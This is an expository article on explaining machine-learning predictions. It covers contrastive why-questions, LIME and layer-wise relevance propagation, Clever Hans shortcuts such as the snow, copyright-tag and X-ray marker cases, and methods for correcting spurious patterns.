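# Three questions an explanation of a machine-learning prediction should answer

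## The three questions and what each one compares

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that label photographs or sort loan applicants by whether they are likely to repay. The pieces of information in the input are called features, such as an applicant's income, debts and job history, the words of an email, or the pixels of a photograph. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and pick the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score and a cut-off are enough.

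A training algorithm, not a programmer, finds the rule that turns features into scores. It adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs match the known answers in a large collection of past cases as closely as possible. A complex model can have millions of these numbers, and a person who reads through them learns almost nothing about why an applicant got a particular score. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such results. Its methods differ a great deal, partly because people who ask for "an explanation" want different things.

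In an invented example, a bank refuses a woman a loan because its classifier estimates a 24% chance that she will default, and the bank turns down everyone above 20%. She earns €31,000 a year, owes €9,000, started her job eleven months ago and applied through the bank's northern branch.

The bank's credit analyst may ask whether the model relies on the patterns it should. To find out, the analyst compares the features that drove the score with those that an expert in lending would expect to matter. Debts would pass. The branch code would not, if it raised the score only because the northern branch had for years sent nothing but its bad loans to the archive that supplied the training data. That would be a spurious pattern, a regularity in the training data that predicts the label but that the model should not rely on. (Researchers also speak of a "shortcut", or of the "Clever Hans effect",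 after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's body language.)

The applicant is more likely to ask why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it, and what change would reverse the decision. She is comparing the model's output with another output the same model could have given. A good answer might be that her score would have been 19% if her debts had been €6,000.

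She, or a regulator, may also ask whether the bank's decisions are biased. That question might compare her treatment with that of a man with the same finances, or the treatment of all the women who applied that year with that of all the men. Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which such decisions may not lawfully or fairly depend. The decisions could still be biased if sex were left out of the data, because time in the current job may be a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one.

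A true and useful answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. "Your debts were €3,000 too high" tells the applicant what to do next, but not whether the bank lent to men who owed as much. A bank could refuse men and women at equal rates and still use a model that relies on branch codes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a similar range of concerns. The people who build a system ask whether it works as intended, while the people it judges ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or what they could do differently next time.

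### Fact and foil

The idea that "why?" contains an implicit comparison comes from philosophy. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and divided the question into three parts. The topic is the thing that happened. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants, such as a motive or a chain of events. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may wonder why he ate it rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than refusing. The topic is the same in both cases, but "Eve offered him an apple" answers only the first question.

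On this account, "because A" is a good answer to the extent that A favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class. A can do this even if it makes the topic less probable. Van Fraassen imagines ten equally likely candidates, each with a probability of 0.099. A new fact lowers the first to 0.090 and the other nine to a small fraction of that, so the first is now much more likely than any of the others. Similarly, a word in an email can lower a classifier's score for one folder and still explain why the classifier put the email there, if it lowers the other folders' scores more.

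Alan Garfinkel made the point at about the same time with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which Miller (2021) retells in *Contrastive explanation*. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. The journalist wanted to know why Sutton robbed rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than something else.

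The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the two sides their current names, the fact for what happened and the foil for the alternative. Under his difference condition, an answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening. Miller applies this condition to a program that labels a picture as a crow. A beak, feathers, wings and feet all count towards "crow", but a magpie has them too, so they don't explain why the program did not choose "magpie". The useful answer is that the bird in the picture lacks a magpie's white plumage. This kind of answer is called a contrastive explanation.

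An earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), did the most to bring the idea into computer science. Miller reviewed more than 250 works from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why one thing (the fact) happened instead of another (the foil), even when they don't mention the foil. They usually ask because they expected the foil. For example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", and "because she was hot" answers that question. The same answer fails if the questioner wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is an equally good reason to turn it on. Explaining is easier when only the differences between fact and foil matter, but someone has to work out which foil the questioner has in mind.

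Some philosophers dispute this. Dennis Temple argued in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988) that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a longer proposition. Lipton replied that answering the longer question requires a full explanation of P and another of why Q did not happen, which is more than the questioner wants. Others hold that some questions, typically those people ask out of curiosity, have no foil. The dispute matters less for classifiers than for human affairs, because a classifier has a fixed list of outputs that shows what the possible foils are.

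The evidence from users is also more mixed than the philosophy. In 2009 Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed people examples of a system's behaviour with different automatic explanations, then tested their understanding of it. Explanations of why the system did something improved understanding and trust. Explanations of why it did not do something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately. So even if people prefer contrastive questions, a contrastive answer won't necessarily teach them more.

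In a yes-or-no decision, naming the foil doesn't narrow the question by itself. The refused applicant's foil is "granted", which just means "not refused", and Lipton argued that asking "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for every cause of P. Someone must also choose a successful application to compare with hers. This could be her own application with a small change, or a real application from somebody else. In a 2021 paper, Miller treated the second comparison as a separate form of question, "why P here but Q there?", and knew of no work on it in explainable AI at the time.

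Complaints of bias often take that form, and the answer can depend on the choice of comparison. Van Fraassen discusses a university that admitted a lower share of women than of men, even though each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women tended to apply to the departments that admitted fewer people. If we know only the university-wide rates, the fact that Janet is a woman seems to explain why the university turned her down. Once we know that she applied in history, her sex adds nothing to the prediction.

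The question of whether a model relies on the right patterns is less clearly a why-question of this type. If it has a foil, the foil is an expert's way of reaching the decision, not a different decision. An analyst can worry about the model's reliance on the branch code even when the refusal was correct and surprised nobody.

### Earlier lists of questions

Researchers have drawn up longer lists. Brian Lim and Anind Dey identified eight kinds of question about software that reacts to its surroundings, such as phone apps that sense what the user is doing. Lim, Yang and colleagues later applied the list to machine learning in general in *Why these Explanations?* (2019). People ask about the inputs, the output, the other possible outputs and the system's certainty, and they ask "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to". The first three call for a plain report. The question about certainty comes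 closer to a comparison, since the answer helps a user decide whether to consider another output. The last four compare one output with another that the same system might have given, so they belong with the applicant's question about her refusal. None of the eight concerns whether the system ought to use its inputs as it does, or whether it treats people alike.

The wording of a question doesn't reliably show what the person wants to know. Lim and Dey found that people who wanted to know how a mobile app would behave in a new situation sometimes asked "what if" and sometimes acted out the situation and then read the "why" explanation.

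In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a larger question bank, starting from what existing algorithms could explain, and used it in interviews with 20 designers of AI products. In a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) matched typical questions to techniques so that a design team could choose a method based on what users ask. Starting from the algorithms left gaps in the bank. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applied it to people working with an AI system and found several recurring needs that it did not contain.

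A British list of six kinds of explanation, from the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, does include fairness. As Mittelstadt reports in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the six cover the rationale for a decision, who is responsible, what data went in, and the steps taken on fairness, on safety and performance, and on social impact. But an account of the steps an organisation took on fairness is not the same as a comparison of how its model treated two groups.

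### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation can cover one prediction, such as this refusal, or describe how the model behaves over all its inputs. The applicant needs only the first kind. The analyst can find a spurious pattern in a single case, but needs many cases to learn how often it matters. A claim about groups always rests on many decisions. Mittelstadt warns that a simplified account of one prediction is accurate only for a "slice" of the model. For example, debts may decide the outcome for an applicant who owes €9,000 but not for one who owes nothing.

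The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. A person can read a model directly and follow its whole logic only if it is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions between them. If the bank added up points from a one-page table, for example, the analyst could check each line and the applicant could count how many points she was missing. Other models require post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the output after training. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model, so researchers ask about its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what drove the output. Reading a model directly avoids this problem, but it does not show whether the points table turns down more women than men, because that depends on who applies.

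The methods fall into seven main families. A directly readable model, such as a points table or a small decision tree, is its own explanation. A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers train to copy the outputs of a complex one. Feature attribution methods, such as the widely used LIME, give each feature a number for its share in one prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed input for which the model gives a different output. Example-based methods retrieve the training cases that the model treats as most similar to the current one. Methods that inspect a model's internals look for what its individual parts respond to. Fairness measures compare outcomes or errors between groups of people.

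Feature attribution also relies on a comparison, although it may seem only to weigh each feature. To say how much a salary contributed to a loan decision, the method has to replace it with another salary. The replacement comes from a reference input or reference data, called the baseline, and Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter point out that there is no clear rule for choosing it.

### Many kinds of explanation, or one

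Pluralists hold that explanation methods do different jobs, since different questions need different explanations and different tests of success. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, separates four types of explanation. One exposes a model's inner mechanism, one makes a particular output understandable, one supports general expectations about how the model will behave, and one justifies using the model in its social setting. Yao sorts them by what a person could change by knowing them, and argues that none reduces to another, just as an account of the electrons in a processor does not replace an account of the program. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, add a practical reason. An engineer looking for a fault needs a faithful explanation, while a layperson using the model's advice may accept a less faithful one if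 it is shorter, so no single ranking of methods will suit both.

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, take a more deflationary view. They list seven questions that Alice, an imagined user, might reasonably ask after her spam filter catches an email, then rule out six. The first, what spam really is, concerns the world and not the filter. They interpret two others, why the filter classified this email as spam and how it works, as questions about how engineers built it, and current algorithms ignore that history. Two more, whether it works like her old filter and why it disagrees with her, have trivial answers, because two complex models hardly ever compute the same function and a complex model is unlikely to match Alice's judgments. Explanation algorithms address the sixth, what separates spam from other mail in the training data, only as a by-product.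 The remaining question is how the filter tells spam from other mail, which they restate as how one can represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people understand.

Even describing a model in understandable terms can be hard, because a simpler function usually copies the model less exactly, and the model's own attributes may have no name in ordinary language. For example, a filter that relies on a statistical blend of thousands of word counts may be harder to describe than one that checks for the word "money".

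Two of the eliminations seem too hasty. If Alice's question has a foil, as in "why spam rather than not spam?", the answer is the few words whose alteration would have let the email through, and it needs no history of how the filter was built. Renftle and colleagues mention this answer before settling on the other reading. It needs no simplified function either, since, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter observe, one can compute the altered input exactly. Where a model differs from an expert also matters, even though it is trivial that they differ. The bank's analyst, for example, would want to know that the difference is the branch code.

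The deflationary view is stronger on fairness. Renftle and colleagues warn that the link between a simpler function and words like "trust" or "fairness" is far from clear, and the loan example supports this. Even if a surrogate copied the bank's classifier perfectly and reproduced every refusal, the regulator would still need the other applicants' files and a standard of equal treatment before calling any refusal biased.

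## A wolf detector that used snow and a horse detector that used a copyright tag

Researchers can most easily study whether a model relies on the right patterns when they already know the answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They used only 20 training pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and then ran the classifier on 60 more. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

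They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with explanations, which showed the patches that counted most towards each prediction, and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25.

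An explanation can help people recognise a flaw, but this one was easy to spot. The researchers had planted it, snow is visible and has a name, and two of the ten pictures revealed the pattern, which is probably why 12 students guessed it without explanations. There was no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and hearing the same questions again may be enough to make people suspicious. The students also never saw a good classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations would have lowered their trust in that too. Patterns that nobody suspects, such as the hospital marks that later X-ray classifiers relied on, are a harder test.

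Another experiment in the same paper is more convincing on some of these points because nobody had planted the flaw. A classifier sorted messages from an old internet archive into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94.0% accuracy on test messages. It relied partly on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A second classifier, trained after researchers deleted many such words, scored only 88.6% on the archive, but it scored 69.0% on web pages about the same two subjects, compared with 57.3% for the first. People with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and usually picked the one that did better on the web pages. A general loss of trust could not have produced that result, since they had to choose between two models.

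### How LIME works

The explanations came from LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is a feature attribution method that needs no access to the model's internal numbers, only the ability to run the model on new inputs. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. (For a text, the units are words.)
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
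3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for "wolf".
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the scores from the patches present in each copy. The formula may use only a few patches, say ten, so that a person can take it in.
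6. Read off the weights in the formula. A patch with a large positive weight pushed the score towards "wolf", and one with a negative weight pushed it away.

The fifth step minimises the sum, over all copies z, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². Here f(z) is the classifier's score for the copy, g(z) is the formula's prediction and π(z) is the weight from the fourth step. Suppose a picture has just two patches, snow and muzzle, and scores 0.90 for "wolf". If the score drops to 0.20 without the snow and to 0.88 without the muzzle, the formula gives the snow a weight of about 0.70 and the muzzle about 0.02.

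The formula approximates the classifier only for images similar to one picture. Even there, it may fit badly if the score changes in complicated ways as patches disappear, though LIME can measure and report the fit. Patches also can't express some patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where the tint covers the whole image and no patch is responsible. Grey is also only one possible baseline, so the weights might differ if the method painted the missing patches white.

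The researchers tested LIME's faithfulness on classifiers of book and DVD reviews. These classifiers were simple enough for the researchers to know which words each one used, at most ten per review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. That is encouraging, but the same check isn't possible on the complex models for which people need LIME, because nobody has a list of the features those models use.

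### The horse and the copyright tag

The horse detector's flaw was accidental. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises a picture's local textures and edges, and the other was a deep neural network. They detected horses about equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the horse pictures above the rest, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the neural network.

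Heatmaps of the pixels that affected each prediction highlighted horses and riders for the network. For the Fisher vector classifier, they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The test pictures had the tags too, so relying on them did not lower its test score. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

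A heatmap only suggests what a model relies on, so the team edited some pictures to check. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". I put more weight on these edits than on the heatmaps, because the team changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

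The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Unlike LIME, this method uses the model's internal calculations. A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit adds up signals from the layer before. LRP starts from the final score for "horse" and divides it among the units of the previous layer, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, they get 4 and 2. In general, unit i receives

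R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, and k runs over all the units that feed into j. Because each step only divides up what is there, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

LRP differs from the older gradient method, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. When Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played the video game Breakout, LRP highlighted the ball, while the gradient highlighted the area around it, where the ball's presence would have changed the score most.

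### Why one explanation is not enough

Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. An analyst who looked at one of these would have seen a heatmap highlighting something else, perhaps the horse or a hurdle, and might have approved the classifier. Ten random horse pictures would all lack the tag about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). If a spurious pattern occurs in only 1% of pictures, a random sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time. So it takes many explanations to support the claim that a model is sound.

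Few people have the patience to read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing which ones to show. It first scores each feature by its total weight across all the explanations. It then repeatedly picks the case that adds the most important features not yet shown. People shown these cases were better at choosing between the two religion classifiers than people shown random ones.

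Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the explanations instead. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links each to those most similar to it. Spectral clustering then looks for groups of heatmaps with many links inside the group and few to the outside. It represents the links as a matrix and computes the matrix's eigenvalues, a list of numbers in which a large gap indicates that the groups are well separated. A person then inspects the groups and works out what the members of each have in common. Because SpRAy compares heatmaps rather than photographs, two pictures that look nothing alike end up in the same group if the model treated them the same way.

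The Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other equipment, and the other two on the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the sound model of the two. The network accepted only square pictures, so the team had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the edge. On aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue bands, and the network had learned to use them as evidence of an aeroplane. The team had already checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Changing how they filled the margins strongly affected the network's output. A later paper, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), adapted SpRAy to larger collections by plotting the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map, where a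 person can look for clusters.

### What makes a pattern spurious

None of these methods can determine whether a model *should* use a pattern. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for instance because it arose by chance or because a third factor affects both variables. A spurious correlation can still be useful. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so one could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, although neither causes the other.

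That example comes from *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026), which reviews how machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious". Very few of the 65 papers in the first round of the review relied on a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by what it does in practice, and Bell and Wang sort these judgments into four "frames". A model should use correlations that are relevant to the task (relevance), that hold in unseen data (generalizability), that a person would use for the same task (human-likeness), and that are not socially or ethically harmful (harmfulness).

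Snow fails the statistical test because changing the animal from a husky to a wolf would not cause snow. Snow is also irrelevant if the task is to identify the animal rather than the scene.

Generalizability depends on where the classifier will be used. It would mislabel the huskies in photographs of a sled race, but the snow rule might work well for years on a wildlife camera on a mountain where huskies appear only with summer hikers. I think the rule is only partly human-like. People also use the setting, and someone who glimpses a grey animal in a remote snowy forest may reasonably think of a wolf, but they would change their mind on seeing a collar. The harm depends on how the label is used. A mistake is trivial in a holiday album but serious if a farmer uses the classifier to decide whether to shoot.

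The frames can also disagree about less artificial cases. The Fisher vector classifier in the horse study recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. A boat could count against the label "boat" because it hid some of the water. Most boats outside the collection are on water too, and people use that clue themselves, although it can look irrelevant to the task because water is not part of a boat. The rule fails mainly in unusual cases, such as a shipwreck on land, which the classifier labelled "aeroplane". An analyst who finds such a pattern has to decide whether those cases matter for the job.

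### Correcting the model

If the spurious pattern is a word, the simplest fix is to delete it from the data and retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people without expertise in machine learning explanations from the worse religion classifier and asked them to mark words for deletion. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which these people had never seen.

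Nobody can delete a watermark or a colour cast from a classifier that easily. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods of correction under deliberately hard conditions. They used five kinds of image, each with a known spurious pattern:

- artificial squares, where the classifier should judge the brightness of the square but could use the background
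- faces, smiling or not, with a watermark of varying strength
- faces, blond or not, where the person's sex was the spurious pattern
- tissue samples with or without breast cancer, where the colour cast revealed the hospital
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, where size was the spurious pattern

All but the follicles came in two versions, which made nine datasets. Each of those eight versions had only 800 images for training and 200 for validation (choosing between variants of a model). The rarest combinations of class and pattern, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, made up 1%, or eight training images and two validation images. The uncorrected classifiers readily learned the spurious patterns. One tissue classifier was right on 99.0% of the validation images but on only 55.3% of test images in which the hospital no longer predicted the diagnosis.

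Four of the five methods need labels showing which training images contain the spurious pattern. These labels rarely exist, so Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, which gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets. The labels were almost perfect for the squares, where the pattern was simple. In one set of faces, however, SpRAy labelled 30 unsmiling people as having a strong watermark, and only 20% of those labels were correct. It produced no usable labels for hair colour. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand, already knowing what they were looking for. Someone without that knowledge would probably do worse.

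These conditions were much harder than in the horse study, where the tag was either there or not and appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures. Also, some of the failures were only failures to label the intended pattern. In the tissue images, for example, SpRAy grouped some samples by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and in one version of the data all of those samples were healthy. That finding would be useful to an analyst who wants to know what else a model may be relying on.

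The five methods intervene in different places:

- *Deep feature reweighting* retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- *Group DRO* retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly.
- *P-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious pattern, and removes that component from every image's representation.
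- *RR-ClArC* uses the same kind of direction but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) generates altered images that flip the classifier's decision. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, picks out those in which the true class has not changed. These go back into the training data with their original label.

The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four combinations of class and pattern, so rare groups count as much as common ones. The four methods that need labels received the true labels. The first column of results gives the mean over all nine datasets, and the hair and tissue columns cover the versions with a single rare group.

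| Method | All nine | Hair colour | Tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 76.9% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 78.6% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 87.2% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, and the three methods that build on explanation techniques had the best averages. But there are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Bender is one of the developers of CFKD. The teacher in these experiments was a model, not a person, and the researchers had trained it on unbiased data, which an organisation with a biased dataset would not have. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it works best with fresh images and here had to reuse ones that the network had mostly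 memorised. On one version of the tissue data, CFKD achieved nothing, and Delzer and Bender could not establish why.

Wrong labels can make a correction useless or even harmful. RR-ClArC's result on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected classifier, when it used labels from SpRAy instead of the true ones. Choosing a method's settings was also partly luck, because most of the datasets had only two validation images for each rare group.

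### Models trained without labels

The classifiers above learned their spurious patterns from labelled examples. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on a huge collection of data without labels for any particular task. It turns each image into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to images it treats as similar, and the developers train a small classifier on those lists. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found spurious patterns in foundation models themselves, and any classifier built on such a model can inherit them. A journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

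The team used BiLRP, an existing extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of patches, one from each image. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures to their captions, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a written logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP sorted eight kinds of truck and similar vehicles with 85.0% accuracy, but this fell to 80.5% after the researchers added the logo to every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the trucks themselves, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people holding the fish. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy at telling 16 kinds of fish apart fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins.

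Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. Words in a picture help CLIP match it to its caption, so CLIP learns to rely on them heavily. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is easy to match.

The researchers found a similar fault in a model that inspects factory products by comparing each photograph with pictures of flawless ones. The model relied partly on fine-grained noise. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths that noise away, the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported widespread faults of this sort in models that look for anomalies and traced them to the models' structure, although the later paper presents its findings on unlabelled training as the first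 of their kind. The 2020 paper also reported that combining several flawed detectors reduced the problem.

Kauffmann and colleagues restored the factory model's performance by blurring the photographs before inspection. In CLIP, they removed the internal features that responded most strongly to text, which brought accuracy on the trucks with the added logo back up to 85.0%. They argue for making such corrections in the foundation model, because otherwise every developer who builds on it has to find and fix the same fault. But a pattern can be spurious for one task and essential for another. A CLIP model that ignores writing may be better at recognising trucks, but it would presumably be worse at recognising shops by their signs.

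## X-ray classifiers that relied on hospital marks

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, partly to help hospitals that were short of laboratory tests, and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such networks had learned and concluded that most of their accuracy came from spurious patterns, such as the lettering on the images.

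The training data made this likely. Most groups had taken their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and their X-rays of other people from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with lungs. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. The horse photographs were a milder case, because most had no copyright tag and the classifier had to learn something else for those. Giving more weight to rare groups can't help here either, since the second collection contains no COVID-19 patients.

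DeGrave told Physics World in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that few groups had released their trained networks. The team therefore trained a typical network of its own, and hundreds of variants, on two datasets. The first imitated the published work. Its COVID-19 images came from a repository of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, gathered by volunteers from scientific papers and websites. Its other images came from a repository of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital.

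The second dataset was meant to be fairer because both parts came from the Valencia region of Spain. A repository of 1,596 images from several hospitals supplied the COVID-19 cases, and another repository of 96,270 images from a single hospital supplied the rest.

### What the test at new hospitals showed

The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. This presumably means half of their lead over guessing, since halving even a perfect AUC would give 0.5.

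The researchers expected networks trained on the Spanish images to do better, but these networks also did well on familiar sources and badly on unfamiliar ones. The two parts of the dataset still differed, even though they came from the same region.

A drop at a new hospital can have other causes, and the team tested several. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so the model's size did not explain it. The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays in scientific papers probably show visible signs of COVID-19, but the Spanish patients counted as positive if they had a positive laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal. The gap remained, however, when the team counted only Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

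An earlier study of pneumonia shows how knowing the hospital can improve a score. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from both systems together, but 0.805 on those from the first and 0.733 on those from the second. The combined figure is higher because pneumonia was far more common in the first system's images (34.2%) than in the second's (1.2%). Ranking the images by hospital system alone, with all of the first system's above all of the second's, gives an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images, so the source was easy to detect. At a third hospital system, where knowing the source didn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.815.

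Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was in the training images from each of the two hospital systems. When it was equally common in both, the network did about as well at the third system as at the two it was trained on. When it was about ten times as common in one as in the other, the network improved at those two systems but not at the third.

Tests of this kind can show that a network relies on something that does not carry over to other hospitals, but they can't identify what it is. They also miss any spurious pattern that the new hospital shares.

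### What the explanations added

To find out what the COVID-19 networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues first made heatmaps with a feature attribution method called Expected Gradients. It blends a baseline image gradually into the X-ray and tracks how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel along the way. The share of pixel i is the average of

(x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

over many baseline images x′ and many points on the way from x′ to the X-ray x. Here f is the score, and the derivative measures how much it changes with the pixel. The baselines were training images of people without COVID-19, so each heatmap explains why an image scored differently from those.

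Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers (letters that mark the left or right side of the body), as well as arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19. These areas probably reflect how the patient stood and which side the X-ray was taken from.

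The team also generated versions of the X-rays with the opposite diagnosis, using a technique called CycleGAN. One network, G, learns to turn images without COVID-19 into images that could pass for the other kind, and a second network, F, learns the reverse. Each has an opponent that tries to tell its products from real X-rays, and it improves by fooling that opponent. A further penalty applies if a round trip does not restore the original:

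average of ‖F(G(X)) − X‖ + average of ‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖,

where X is an image without COVID-19, Y is an image with it, and the bars stand for the total difference between pixels. This discourages needless changes.

Some of the changes made medical sense, such as cloudier lungs when the technique added COVID-19 and clearer lungs when it removed the disease. But the generating networks also frequently added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. A heatmap can show that the lungs mattered, but a generated image also shows how they would have to change.

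CycleGAN learns from the two collections of images without using the classifier, so its changes show only what a classifier could have used. The team therefore ran the generated images through the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. This makes the images rough counterfactual explanations. Their changes are far larger than the minimum needed to reverse the diagnosis, and because lungs, letters and borders all change together, the images don't show which of these changes affected the classification.

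Editing one thing at a time answers that better. When the researchers swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image (an increase of 13.85 in log odds) and fell about 280-fold for the positive one (a decrease of 5.63). For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker can outweigh everything else in the picture, but not how often it does.

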